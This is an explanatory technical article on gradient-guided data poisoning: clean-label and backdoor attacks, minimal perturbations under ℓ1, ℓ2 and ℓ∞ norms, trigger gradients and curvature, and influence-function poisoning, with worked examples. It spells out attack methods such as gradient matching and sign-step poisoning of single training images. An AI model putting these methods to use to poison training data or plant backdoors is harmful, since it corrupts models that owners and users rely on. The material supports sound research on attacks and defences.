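# Minimal gradient-aligned perturbations in data poisoning of neural networks

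## What is data poisoning, and which gradients guide it?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The alteration is often a perturbation, a small change to an existing example, such as a faint shift in the pixels of a photograph. Researchers studying minimal gradient-aligned perturbations ask how small such a change can be and still work, and in which direction it has to point. No single theorem goes by that name. The answers come from several lines of work, on neural networks and on much simpler models, and most of them use the gradient, which ordinary training also uses.

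A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Each training example consists of an input x and a label y, and a loss measures how far the network's output for x is from y. The training loss is the average of these losses over the training data. Gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly computing its gradient, which is the set of its derivatives with respect to every parameter, and moving each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (Fowl, 2022) describes the common version, in which each step uses only a small random batch of examples. A training example affects the finished model through the gradients it contributes to these steps, so anyone who can alter the example can alter the steps.

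If the operator of a mail filter retrains it on messages that users have marked as spam or harmless, anyone with an account can supply training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example of such a service, PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files. PDFRate let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a hostile user could have submitted false corrections until the detector became unreliable.

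### Kinds of attack

A spammer might poison the mail filter for different reasons. An availability attack aims to lower the filter's overall accuracy until its owner stops using it. A targeted attack aims to get one chosen message through while everything else works as before. A backdoor attack plants a pattern, called the backdoor trigger, in the training data. For example, the spammer might add an odd phrase only to messages marked harmless, so that any later message containing the phrase passes.

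Some attacks fall between a general loss of accuracy and an error on one chosen input. Muñoz-González and colleagues, for example, tried to make a classifier of handwritten digits mistake eights for threes. With poison points making up less than 4% of the training data, the error rate on eights rose from about 20% to about 50%, while the error rates on other digits changed little. People who poison data are also not always criminals. Fowl treats availability poisoning as a way for a company to publish its users' images while making them useless for training someone else's model.

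Poisoning differs from changing an input after training has finished. A spammer who rewords a message until it passes the existing filter has not changed the filter. The reworded message is an adversarial example, and Fowl notes that poisoning is generally considered harder, because the poisoner does not know what parameters the victim's training will produce. A backdoor attacker does both, changing the training data and later the input. The distinction matters when asking how small a perturbation can be. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) gives a short argument about the minimal perturbation that produces a given change in loss. Although the paper is about poisoning, this argument holds the model fixed, so it does not by itself establish how much a training example must change.

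### The two-level problem

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a targeted attack with a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag. A human reviewer checks the training images, so the attacker alters a few of them too slightly for the reviewer to notice. These images are called clean-label poisons because their labels still look right. The trained system performs normally in every test but passes the attacker's bag.

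Suppose the training set has N examples and the attacker may alter P of them. The poison fraction is P/N, measured against the whole training set. Write δᵢ for the change to example i, ℓ for the loss on one example and A for the attacker's loss, here the error of the chosen image measured against the wrong label. The attacker's task is then:

minimise A(θ\*(δ)) over δ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for the P poisoned examples and δᵢ = 0 for the others,

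where θ\*(δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The first line describes the attacker, and the second describes the victim, who trains in good faith on the changed data. The attacker never sets the parameters directly, so a choice of δ can be judged only after the victim's training.

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of a change, and what it allows depends on the norm used to measure that size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. A change of (3, −4, 0) to three pixels therefore has size 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. The differences can be much larger on large inputs. Geiping and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which are hard to see. A colour image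 of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so changing every one by 8 gives an ℓ2 size of about 3,100.

Data poisoning would be trivial without a budget limiting the attacker's changes to the training data. Geiping and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could simply insert the target image with the wrong label, and a network flexible enough to fit its training data would learn that label.

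A model with one parameter illustrates both levels. Suppose it predicts θx, its loss is ½(θx − y)², and its training data are the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). Least squares gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = 5/5 = 1, so the model predicts 3 for the input 3. The attacker wants it to predict 2 for that input, and may move the input of the second example by at most 0.2. The best move is from 2 to 2.2. The victim retrains and obtains θ = 5.4/5.84 ≈ 0.925, the prediction falls to about 2.77, and the attacker's loss drops from 0.5 to 0.30.

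### The gradients involved

That example was easy because a formula gives the result of the victim's training. When there is no such formula, an attacker needs derivatives to find the direction in which to perturb the training data. For the loss ½(θx − y)², each relevant derivative can be written in one line.

| Quantity | What it measures | For ½(θx − y)² |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How one example's loss changes as the example changes, with the model fixed | θ(θx − y) |
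| Parameter gradient, g | How a loss changes as the parameters change | x(θx − y) |
| Mixed derivative, J | How an example's parameter gradient changes as the example changes | 2θx − y |
| Hessian, H | How the parameter gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters change | x², averaged over the training examples |
| Input Hessian | How the input gradient changes as the example changes | θ² |

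For a network with p parameters and d-dimensional inputs, g has p entries and the input gradient has d. J is a p × d matrix, and H is a p × p matrix.

The input gradient is the natural guide for an adversarial example because the model stays fixed, but it can give no guidance for poisoning. In the example above, the model fits the point (2, 2) exactly, so θx − y is zero, and so are the point's input and parameter gradients. Moving the point still changed the model. The mixed derivative there is 2 × 1 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the point's parameter gradient becomes nonzero as soon as the point moves. J describes this change in the parameter gradient, and H determines how far the parameters move before the gradients of all the examples balance again. The parameter gradient of the attacker's loss then determines whether that movement helps the attacker.

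### Why an exact solution is costly

For a model whose training loss has a single minimum, these pieces combine into a formula for the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the poisoned example. Influence functions, which estimate how one training example affects a model, are based on the same formula. It requires the inverse of H, which Muñoz-González and colleagues estimate takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p² to compute. With a million parameters, which is modest for a deep network, H has a trillion entries. Some methods avoid writing H out, but they still assume that training has reached its minimum to good numerical accuracy, and deep network training usually stops well before that.

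The attacker can instead treat the whole training run as one long computation and differentiate through it. The straightforward way stores the intermediate results of every step, which would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The gradient also points downhill only from the current δ, so the attacker has to recompute it after each adjustment, and the final δ is not guaranteed to be the best one.

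The field's history is largely a series of ways around this computation. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), researchers had previously studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can, and its solution shifts smoothly as a training point moves, so Biggio and colleagues could follow the gradient of the error directly. In their example runs, with 100 training images of handwritten digits, adding a single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, though part of the rise came from that point's wrong label. The approach was harder to apply to neural networks. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) derived the gradient for one step of training, but its mixed derivative was too awkward to compute,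 so the paper estimated the result by slightly changing the input's coordinates one at a time. Using a second network to generate the poisons made this up to 239 times faster. In the same year, Muñoz-González and colleagues ran gradient descent backwards to recover its intermediate states without storing them. As a proof of concept, they reported the first end-to-end poisoning of a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. MetaPoison (W. Ronny Huang and colleagues, 2020) differentiated through only a few steps of training and was the first method to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it required roughly 8,900 passes through the training data. Their own method, gradient matching, replaces the two-level problem with the goal of making the poisoned examples' gradient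 point the same way as the attacker's, which extended the attack to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

Geiping and colleagues called direct optimisation intractable for deep networks, but Engstrom and colleagues later computed exact gradients through a full training run by saving a few states and replaying the stretches between them. This takes as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs, where T is the number of training steps and k is a constant that the user picks. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is five runs, not counting the extra work of differentiating a derivative. On ordinary training routines the resulting gradients were often infinite and of little use, so the researchers modified the routine to respond more smoothly to changes in the data. They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Their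 second test was more realistic, because an attacker cannot choose how the victim trains. They inserted the same poisons into an unmodified routine, and accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. However, the perturbations were not small, as the altered images only had to keep valid pixel values.

### Two meanings of "smallest"

The smallest poison can mean the one that changes each example least, which is the quantity ε limits, or the one that changes the fewest examples. Geiping and colleagues kept both low. They changed 0.05% of ImageNet's training images, or more than 500 photographs, by at most 8 per pixel value, and their attack succeeded against a newly trained 18-layer network 80% of the time.

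An attacker can often buy a reduction in one with an increase in the other. Granziol and Flynn work out the exchange rate for a backdoor in linear regression on random data. The attacker adds a fixed pattern of strength a to a fraction f of all the training examples and flips their labels from −1 to +1. With very weak regularisation (the penalty that trainers put on large parameters) the model's average response to a new input carrying the pattern is

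2a²f / (1 + a²f).

The average response depends on the strength a and the poisoned fraction f only through the product a²f, so doubling the strength makes up for cutting the number of poisoned examples to a quarter. For example, a pattern of strength 1 in 4% of the data gives the same average response as one of strength 2 in 1%. The strength is squared because the pattern appears twice, first in the training data, where it shapes the parameters, and again in the input that triggers the backdoor. Attacks with the same a²f can still succeed at slightly different rates, because the spread of the responses around their average depends separately on f.

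Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, even if the attacker has never seen the rest of the training data. Their theorem requires the poisoned input's ℓ2 norm to grow roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples it has to outweigh, and they don't address whether a defender would notice such an extreme point. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since the attack reached a 100% success rate with much shorter inputs in their experiments on standard datasets.

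## What is the smallest input change that changes a loss by a given amount?

The adversarial-example problem is to find the smallest input change that raises a trained model's loss on that input by a given amount, with the model held fixed. It is much easier than the two-level problem because the model is not retrained. Granziol and Flynn use its solution to predict what a backdoor trigger leaves behind in the gradients of a poisoned model.

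Write L(x) for the loss on an input x with a fixed label. In this section g means the input gradient, not the parameter gradient. A small change δ alters the loss by approximately g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The cheapest change that raises the loss by ΔL therefore solves:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g·δ = ΔL.

### The dual norm

The answer depends on how much g·v can reach when v has size at most 1. Mathematicians call this largest value the dual norm of g and write it ‖g‖\*. It is the best possible gain in loss per unit of change. Since δ/‖δ‖ has size 1, every δ satisfies g·δ ≤ ‖g‖\* ‖δ‖. Setting g·δ equal to ΔL gives

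‖δ‖ ≥ ΔL / ‖g‖\*.

Some v of size 1 attains the maximum. If g is not zero, multiplying this v by ΔL/‖g‖\* gives a δ that meets this bound exactly, so the smallest size is ΔL/‖g‖\*. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) derived the same formula for changing a classifier's answer. Their numerator is the gap in probability between the correct class and a rival class, and their denominator is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients.

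The shape of the best change depends on the norm.

- In ℓ2, g·v is ‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and v, so v should point along g. The best change is δ = ΔL g/‖g‖₂², a multiple of the gradient.
- In ℓ∞, every coordinate may move by the same maximum amount, and moving one leaves no less for the others. All of them should move fully in the direction of their gradient's sign. The gains add up to ‖g‖₁, so δ = ΔL sign(g)/‖g‖₁.
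- In ℓ1, the coordinates share one total. It is best to spend all of it on the coordinate k with the largest gradient magnitude, which gives a change of ΔL sign(gₖ)/‖g‖∞ there and zero elsewhere.

The table below lists the three solutions for g = (3, −4, 0) and ΔL = 1. The last three columns give the size of each solution in each norm.

| Norm to minimise | Dual norm of g | Best δ | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size |
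|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | (0.12, −0.16, 0) | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.280 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (1/7, −1/7, 0) | 0.202 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 0.286 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, −1/4, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1/4 = 0.250 |

Each solution is the smallest in its own norm but not in the other two. The solutions are not always unique. In the ℓ∞ case, the third coordinate can take any value between −1/7 and 1/7 because the gradient there is zero. In the ℓ1 case, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that if several gradient coordinates tie for the largest magnitude, any way of dividing the change among them is equally good.

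The ℓ1 solution that Huang and colleagues printed leaves out the sign of the chosen coordinate. With the gradient above, this omission would raise the second coordinate by 1/4, which lowers the loss by 1 instead of raising it by 1.

Strictly speaking, only the ℓ2 solution is gradient-aligned. In the example, its cosine with the gradient is 1, compared with about 0.99 for the ℓ∞ solution and 0.8 for the ℓ1 solution. The misalignment can be much greater on large inputs. If the gradient for the 224 by 224 colour image in the previous section had equal magnitude in every coordinate, the best ℓ1 change would be nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about 0.0026.

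Huang and colleagues compared steps along the gradient with steps along its signs on a small network for handwritten digits. When all the perturbations had the same ℓ2 size, the gradient steps reduced accuracy significantly more. The theory predicts this ranking when size is measured in ℓ2. With equal ℓ∞ sizes, the sign steps should reduce accuracy more.

An attacker with a fixed budget faces the reverse problem of increasing the loss as much as possible with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. To first order, the largest possible increase is ε‖g‖\*. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018), the solutions to the two problems point in the same direction and differ only in size. Fixing the budget keeps the perturbation small but may not change the classifier's answer. Fixing the effect instead changes the answer, but the perturbation may be visible.

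The formula also links the smallest change to the size of the input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for common networks before training, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows like the square root of the number of input coordinates. Doubling the height and width of an image therefore halves the smallest ℓ∞ change, to first order. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation.

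### A trigger whose pixels all have the same strength

Granziol and Flynn apply the first-order formula to a backdoor in a classifier with K classes. Adding the trigger δ to an input makes the poisoned model choose the attacker's target class with probability 1 − q. They assume that the model spreads the remaining q evenly over the other K − 1 classes, so the correct class receives q/(K − 1). The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. This gives

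ΔL = log(K − 1) − log q ≈ g·δ.

Strictly, the middle expression is the loss on the triggered input, which approximately equals the change in loss only if the model was almost certain of the correct class before the trigger was added. If the model had assigned that class a probability of 0.9, the clean input would have had a loss of about 0.11, and ΔL would be smaller than the middle expression by that amount.

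With K = 10 classes and q = 0.01, the correct class ends up with a probability of 1/900, so the loss change is log 9 + log 100, or about 6.80. A trigger that only made the model guess among the ten classes would need a loss change of log 10, or about 2.30.

Granziol and Flynn then restrict each entry of the trigger δ to −a, 0 or a, so the attacker darkens some pixels, brightens others and leaves the rest unchanged. Let S be the set of changed entries and |S| their number. Such a trigger is usually not one of the three solutions above, since the ℓ∞ solution changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient and the ℓ1 solution can change just one. Because the strength a is fixed, the attacker can make the trigger smaller only by changing fewer pixels.

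Under this restriction, every changed entry of a minimal trigger has the same sign as the gradient there. If some changed entry j had the opposite sign, its contribution gⱼδⱼ to the gain would be −a|gⱼ|. Setting δⱼ to zero would then raise the gain by a|gⱼ| with one fewer changed entry, so the trigger would not be minimal. A minimal trigger also leaves entries with zero gradient unchanged, because changing them adds nothing to the gain.

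The proof assumes that the attacker wants a gain of at least ΔL. If the gain had to equal ΔL exactly, with the strength fixed, the rule could fail. For example, if g = (3, 1), a = 1 and ΔL = 2, the only permitted change with a gain of exactly 2 is (1, −1), whose second entry has the opposite sign to the gradient. An attacker would prefer the change (1, 0), which gains 3 with a single pixel. If the strength may vary, the attacker can also remove the wrong entry and scale down the rest until the gain is exactly ΔL.

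Once the signs agree, each changed pixel contributes a|gᵢ|. The contributions add up to ΔL, so dividing by a|S| gives the mean gradient magnitude over the trigger:

(1/|S|) Σ |gᵢ| = ΔL / (a|S|), summing over the entries in S.

Four pixels of strength 1 therefore need a mean magnitude of 6.80/4, or about 1.70.

The published derivation has some confusing slips. Granziol and Flynn average the signed entries gᵢ, which is correct only if the trigger brightens every pixel it changes. For g = (3, −4, 0) and δ = (1/7, −1/7, 0), the signed average over the two changed entries is −0.5, while the formula gives 3.5, the average magnitude. They refer to magnitude in their next sentence, so they evidently mean the average magnitude. Their footnote on signs compares each entry of δ with an entry of the loss change, but the loss change is a single number, so they must mean the gradient. They also use α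 both for the leftover probability, here q, and for the pixel strength, here a. A reader who took these to be the same number would put a = 0.01 into the example and get a mean magnitude of 170 instead of 1.70.

In practice an attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small white square, before the poisoned model exists, and has no reason to expect it to be minimal. Even without minimality, the trigger gives a lower bound on the gradient's mean magnitude. For any trigger with entries of −a, 0 and a, the gain cannot exceed the sum of a|gᵢ| over S, so the mean of |gᵢ| over S is at least ΔL/(a|S|), whatever the signs. If the trigger is minimal, this bound is an equality.

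Granziol and Flynn conclude that the gradient should be larger in the trigger area than where the model responds to the image's ordinary content. The formula supports only part of this, because it sets a minimum for the trigger pixels but no maximum for the others. A larger trigger can also have a smaller mean gradient magnitude, since the minimum falls as the trigger grows. For sixteen pixels of strength 1, it is only about 0.43.

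### When the gradient is nearly zero

The size ΔL/‖g‖\* grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, and with cross-entropy the gradient shrinks whenever the model is confident. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the input gradient as a sum of terms, each multiplied by probability that the model has not assigned to its preferred classes. The main term is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the top class, so at p = 0.999 the slope of the loss is only a thousandth of the slope of the model's scores.

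This makes the estimated size wrong before it makes the direction wrong. When the model is extremely confident, rounding errors make the direction wrong too, and eventually the computed gradient is exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this for trained ballot classifiers, which often assigned one class a probability of exactly 1. Standard gradient attacks then fail, and the model looks more robust than it is. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling the scores before computing the loss, so that the probability left for the other classes is no longer tiny.

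Granziol and Flynn deal with a vanishing gradient by taking the next term of Taylor's formula:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHₓδ,

where Hₓ is the input Hessian. If g is zero, the quadratic term has to supply the whole loss change, so δᵀHₓδ = 2ΔL. Suppose the trigger lies along one eigenvector φ of Hₓ, a direction in which the Hessian only stretches by a factor λ, called the eigenvalue. A trigger with |S| pixels of strength a has ℓ2 length a√|S|, so δ = a√|S| φ. (The paper leaves out the factor a in this line, though its result includes it.) Substituting gives

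λ = 2ΔL / (a²|S|).

For the four-pixel trigger, λ is 2 × 6.80/4, or about 3.40. Hₓ must have an eigenvalue of at least 3.40 even if the trigger is not an eigenvector, because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix Hₓ is at least δᵀHₓδ/‖δ‖₂² for any nonzero δ.

Doubling the trigger's strength halves the gradient it requires and cuts the eigenvalue to a quarter. Granziol and Flynn expect the poison to add a new eigenvalue larger than the existing ones. As with the gradient, the calculation gives a minimum for the new eigenvalue but does not limit the existing ones.

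The values 1.70 and 3.40 are alternatives, since each assumes that one term supplies the whole loss change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, treat both terms together. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of Hₓ, they prove that under the quadratic approximation the smallest ℓ2 change is at least

(‖g‖₂/ν) (√(1 + 2νΔL/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

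This bound approaches ΔL/‖g‖₂ as the curvature ν goes to zero, and √(2ΔL/ν) as the gradient goes to zero. It is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In the example, the gradient is 1.70 in each of the four pixels, so its length is 3.40. If the curvature in the same direction were also 3.40, a change of length 1.24 would be enough, which is shorter than the trigger's length of 2.

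Whether the quadratic term also changes the best direction depends on the model. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) studied ReLU networks, whose scores are piecewise linear in the input. They proved that when there are many classes and the prediction is confident, the input Hessian has essentially one important direction, nearly parallel to the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images, adding the Hessian made little difference where the network was confident and a significant difference where it was not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a weaker alignment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The average cosine was 0.43, rising to 0.90 after adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss).

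Granziol and Flynn justify going to second order by saying that adversarial training makes the input gradient approximately zero. That reason is doubtful because adversarial training also reduces the curvature of the loss, so a small gradient alone does not show that the quadratic term is larger than the linear one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a strong decrease in curvature after adversarial training. They also compared attacks that take one and twenty gradient steps. The original network's accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack and 0.2% under the twenty-step attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step had become almost as effective as twenty.

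### When Taylor's formula can be trusted

As a network becomes more confident in its prediction, the curvature of the loss shrinks toward zero along with the gradient. Singla and colleagues give the input Hessian of a ReLU network as W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, where p lists the class probabilities and W contains the slopes of the scores. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ goes to zero as one probability approaches 1, as *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on continual learning, also shows. The second-order formula can therefore fail on confidently classified inputs, which are the ones that were supposed to need it.

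A two-class model shows how severe the problem is. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the correct class. We assume that it falls linearly as the strength of the four-pixel trigger rises from 0 to 1, that the four pixels contribute equally, and, for simplicity, that the rest of the image has no effect. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.999 to 1/900, so the loss rises by 6.80, as before.

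| Point on the way | Probability of the correct class | Mean gradient magnitude over the trigger | Largest eigenvalue of Hₓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.999 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Trigger at half strength | 0.51 | 1.67 | 11.7 |
| Trigger at full strength | 0.001 | 3.42 | 0.05 |

Using only the gradient at the clean input, the estimated length of the change needed to raise the loss by 6.80 is 990. Adding the curvature at that input reduces the estimate to about 17, but the true length is 2. The error comes from the loss function, since the margin in this example is exactly linear. Applying the dual-norm formula to the margin instead gives the correct length directly.

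The problem is predictable from the error bound in Taylor's formula. If no eigenvalue of Hₓ exceeds M in magnitude anywhere between x and x + δ, the first-order estimate of the loss change is wrong by at most ½M‖δ‖₂². For a trigger of length 2, this guarantees an error of at most a tenth of the 6.80 loss change only if M is at most 0.34. In the example, M is 11.7, so the bound is about 23, more than three times the loss change. For the second-order estimate, bounding the error requires a similar bound on third derivatives.

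The accuracy of the first-order expansion depends on how much the gradient changes over the perturbation. Granziol and Flynn justify the expansion by noting that a small cross changes the input little in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. But turning a few pixels from black to white can switch the model from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in another, which changes the gradient by orders of magnitude. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, but they deliberately studied perturbations too faint to see, and they warn that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size.

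The slopes of a ReLU network jump where one linear piece meets the next, and derivatives at a single point carry no information about the next piece. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimated curvature by comparing gradients a finite distance apart. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) also points out that the gradient can be small at one point and large nearby. Replacing ‖g‖\* with the gradient's largest dual norm over all inputs gives a guaranteed minimum size, but this bound is usually too conservative. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) proposes a tighter bound that combines the local gradient with a limit on how much it can change over the length of the perturbation.

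Part of Granziol and Flynn's first-order result holds exactly, however curved the loss is, if the gradient is averaged along the path from the clean input x to the triggered input x + δ. This is because the total change in loss is the integral of the slope along that path. If a four-pixel trigger raises the loss by 6.80, the gradient magnitude, averaged over the four pixels and along the path, must be at least 1.70. In the table, the four-pixel mean runs from 0.0034 to 3.42 and averages 1.70. The gradient must be large somewhere on the path, but perhaps not at the input where a defender measures it.

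Granziol later found a version of this gap himself. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, models a very wide network by kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between an input and each training example. The poisoned examples form a tight cluster, and a triggered input lies at distance r from it. Similarity falls off with distance on a scale ℓ. If the poison shifts the prediction by Δf, the part of the input Hessian that comes from the prediction's slope has the eigenvalue

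(r²/ℓ⁴) (Δf)².

With ℓ = 1 and a shift of 1, this eigenvalue is 1 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 0.1. At the smaller distance, the triggered input sits near the top of the bump the poison raised in the model's predictions, where the surface is almost flat. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. The poison keeps its full effect there, but the spike that he and Flynn had expected disappears. His formula omits the rest of the Hessian, which is the prediction error multiplied by the prediction's curvature.

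### The trigger comes before the gradient

To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes a trained model's gradient and derives the perturbation from it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger before the victim trains on the poisoned data. The gradient in Granziol and Flynn's formulas comes from the model after this training, so the attacker could not have used it to design the trigger. If the trigger aligns with that gradient, this is because training has fitted the model to the trigger.

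The formulas also have no term for the training set. Suppose one attacker poisons 1% of the training data and another poisons 10%, both with the same trigger, and both models then assign the target class a probability of 0.99. The two cases have the same loss change (6.80), minimum gradient (1.70) and minimum eigenvalue (3.40). Neither attacker can use the formulas to work out how many examples to change or how to change them.

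For a training example, ΔL/‖g‖\* can be misleading about what a small perturbation can do. At the point (2, 2) in the earlier one-parameter example, the input gradient is zero, so the formula gives no finite size, but moving that point slightly helped the attacker.

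## How does a change to one training example reach the retrained model?

A change to a training example can affect the victim's predictions only through the parameters. Influence functions estimate how far retraining would move the parameters, without actually retraining the model. From here on, g is again a parameter gradient, specifically the gradient of the loss on one test input.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the training loss, so that the average of the N parameter gradients is zero. The attacker changes xᵢ to xᵢ + δ. This changes the parameter gradient of example i by about Jδ, and the average by Jδ/N. If the parameters then move by Δθ, the average changes by a further HΔθ. At the new minimum the two changes have to cancel:

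(1/N) Jδ + H Δθ ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹Jδ.

The loss on the test input therefore changes by

ΔL ≈ g·Δθ ≈ −(1/N) g·H⁻¹Jδ.

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to study how removing a data point changes a linear model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning and reduced the computation needed to invert H. The formula needs only the vector H⁻¹g, which an attacker can approximate by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. After that, each training example requires just one more differentiation. Koh and Liang also give a version that replaces Jδ with the exact difference between the example's new and old parameter gradients. This version allows large changes to the example, such as a swapped word or label,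 as long as the model changes little.

Because H is symmetric, g·H⁻¹Jδ equals (JᵀH⁻¹g)·δ. The vector JᵀH⁻¹g has one entry for each coordinate of the training example, and it takes the place that the input gradient had for adversarial examples. By the dual-norm result, the changes that raise the test loss most within a budget ε are:

- in ℓ∞, δ = −ε sign(JᵀH⁻¹g), which raises the loss by (ε/N) ‖JᵀH⁻¹g‖₁;
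- in ℓ2, δ = −ε JᵀH⁻¹g / ‖JᵀH⁻¹g‖₂, which raises it by (ε/N) ‖JᵀH⁻¹g‖₂.

To lower a loss, such as the error on a chosen image measured against a wrong label, an attacker uses the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters as g and reverses both signs.

The smallest change to one example that raises the test loss by ΔL has size N ΔL/‖JᵀH⁻¹g‖\*, which grows in proportion to the training set size N, other things being equal. If the attacker alters P examples, each by at most ε, their effects add to first order. The largest total increase in test loss is then ε times the poison fraction P/N times the average of ‖JᵀH⁻¹g‖\* over the poisoned examples. Halving ε therefore requires twice as many poisoned examples for the same effect. The linear backdoor of Granziol and Flynn requires four times as many; the difference arises because the test input stays the same here.

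### A model with one parameter

We can check the general formula by hand on the two-point fit from the first section, where the model y = θx fits (1, 1) and (2, 2) exactly with θ = 1. Replacing the second input with a variable x, least squares gives θ = (1 + 2x)/(1 + x²), whose derivative at x = 2 is −0.4. With N = 2, H = (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and J = 2, the general formula also gives −(1/N)H⁻¹J = −½ × 0.4 × 2 = −0.4.

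If the test point is (1, 0.5), the model predicts 1, so the loss is 0.125 and g is 0.5. Increasing x changes the loss by about −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 per unit, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss has to decrease x. By this estimate, moving x from 2 to 1.9 raises the loss by 0.020. Retraining gives θ = 4.8/4.61 ≈ 1.041, and the loss actually rises by 0.0215.

The best poison need not follow the second example's own input gradient, which is zero here and would be a poor guide even if it were nonzero. That gradient depends only on the example and the model, but the direction in which the attacker must move x also depends on the test label. If the test label were 1.5 instead of 0.5, g would be −0.5 and the attacker would have to move x up.

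Removing the second example doesn't change θ either, since (1, 1) alone also gives θ = 1. An example can therefore be worth editing even if it has no influence in the usual sense, which is the effect of removing or reweighting it.

With more coordinates, the difference between the two directions is easier to see. Consider logistic regression with labels y = ±1. Let r be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of the training example, and write u for H⁻¹g. Differentiating the loss gives the direction that raises the test loss most:

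−JᵀH⁻¹g = r [ y u − (1 − r)(x·u) θ ].

The example's own input gradient is −r y θ, which always lies along θ, whereas u depends on the test input. After H⁻¹ has stretched some directions and shrunk others, the first term moves a training example towards the test input if their classes differ and away from it if they match.

Because of the factor r in front, examples that the model classifies with near-certainty have almost no leverage. This comes from the loss function, since under the squared loss the point (2, 2) had plenty of leverage even though the model fit it perfectly.

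### An attack that changed single photographs

Koh and Liang tried the sign rule on photographs of dogs and fish. They took Inception v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, froze everything except its top layer, and trained that layer on 900 photographs of each animal. This amounted to training a logistic regression on the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 images separately, they adjusted a training image in small sign steps, retraining after every step, until the model misclassified the test image or they gave up.

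For 335 of the 591 test images (57%), changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the model's prediction. Changing two was enough for 77%, and with ten the attack failed on only one test image. A single changed image could also flip the predictions on several test images at once, as it did for 16 of 30 pictures of the first author's dog in one trial.

These changes were very small. The altered image had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so saving it in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes. An attacker would have to supply the pixels at higher precision, so the result is more of mathematical interest than a practical threat.

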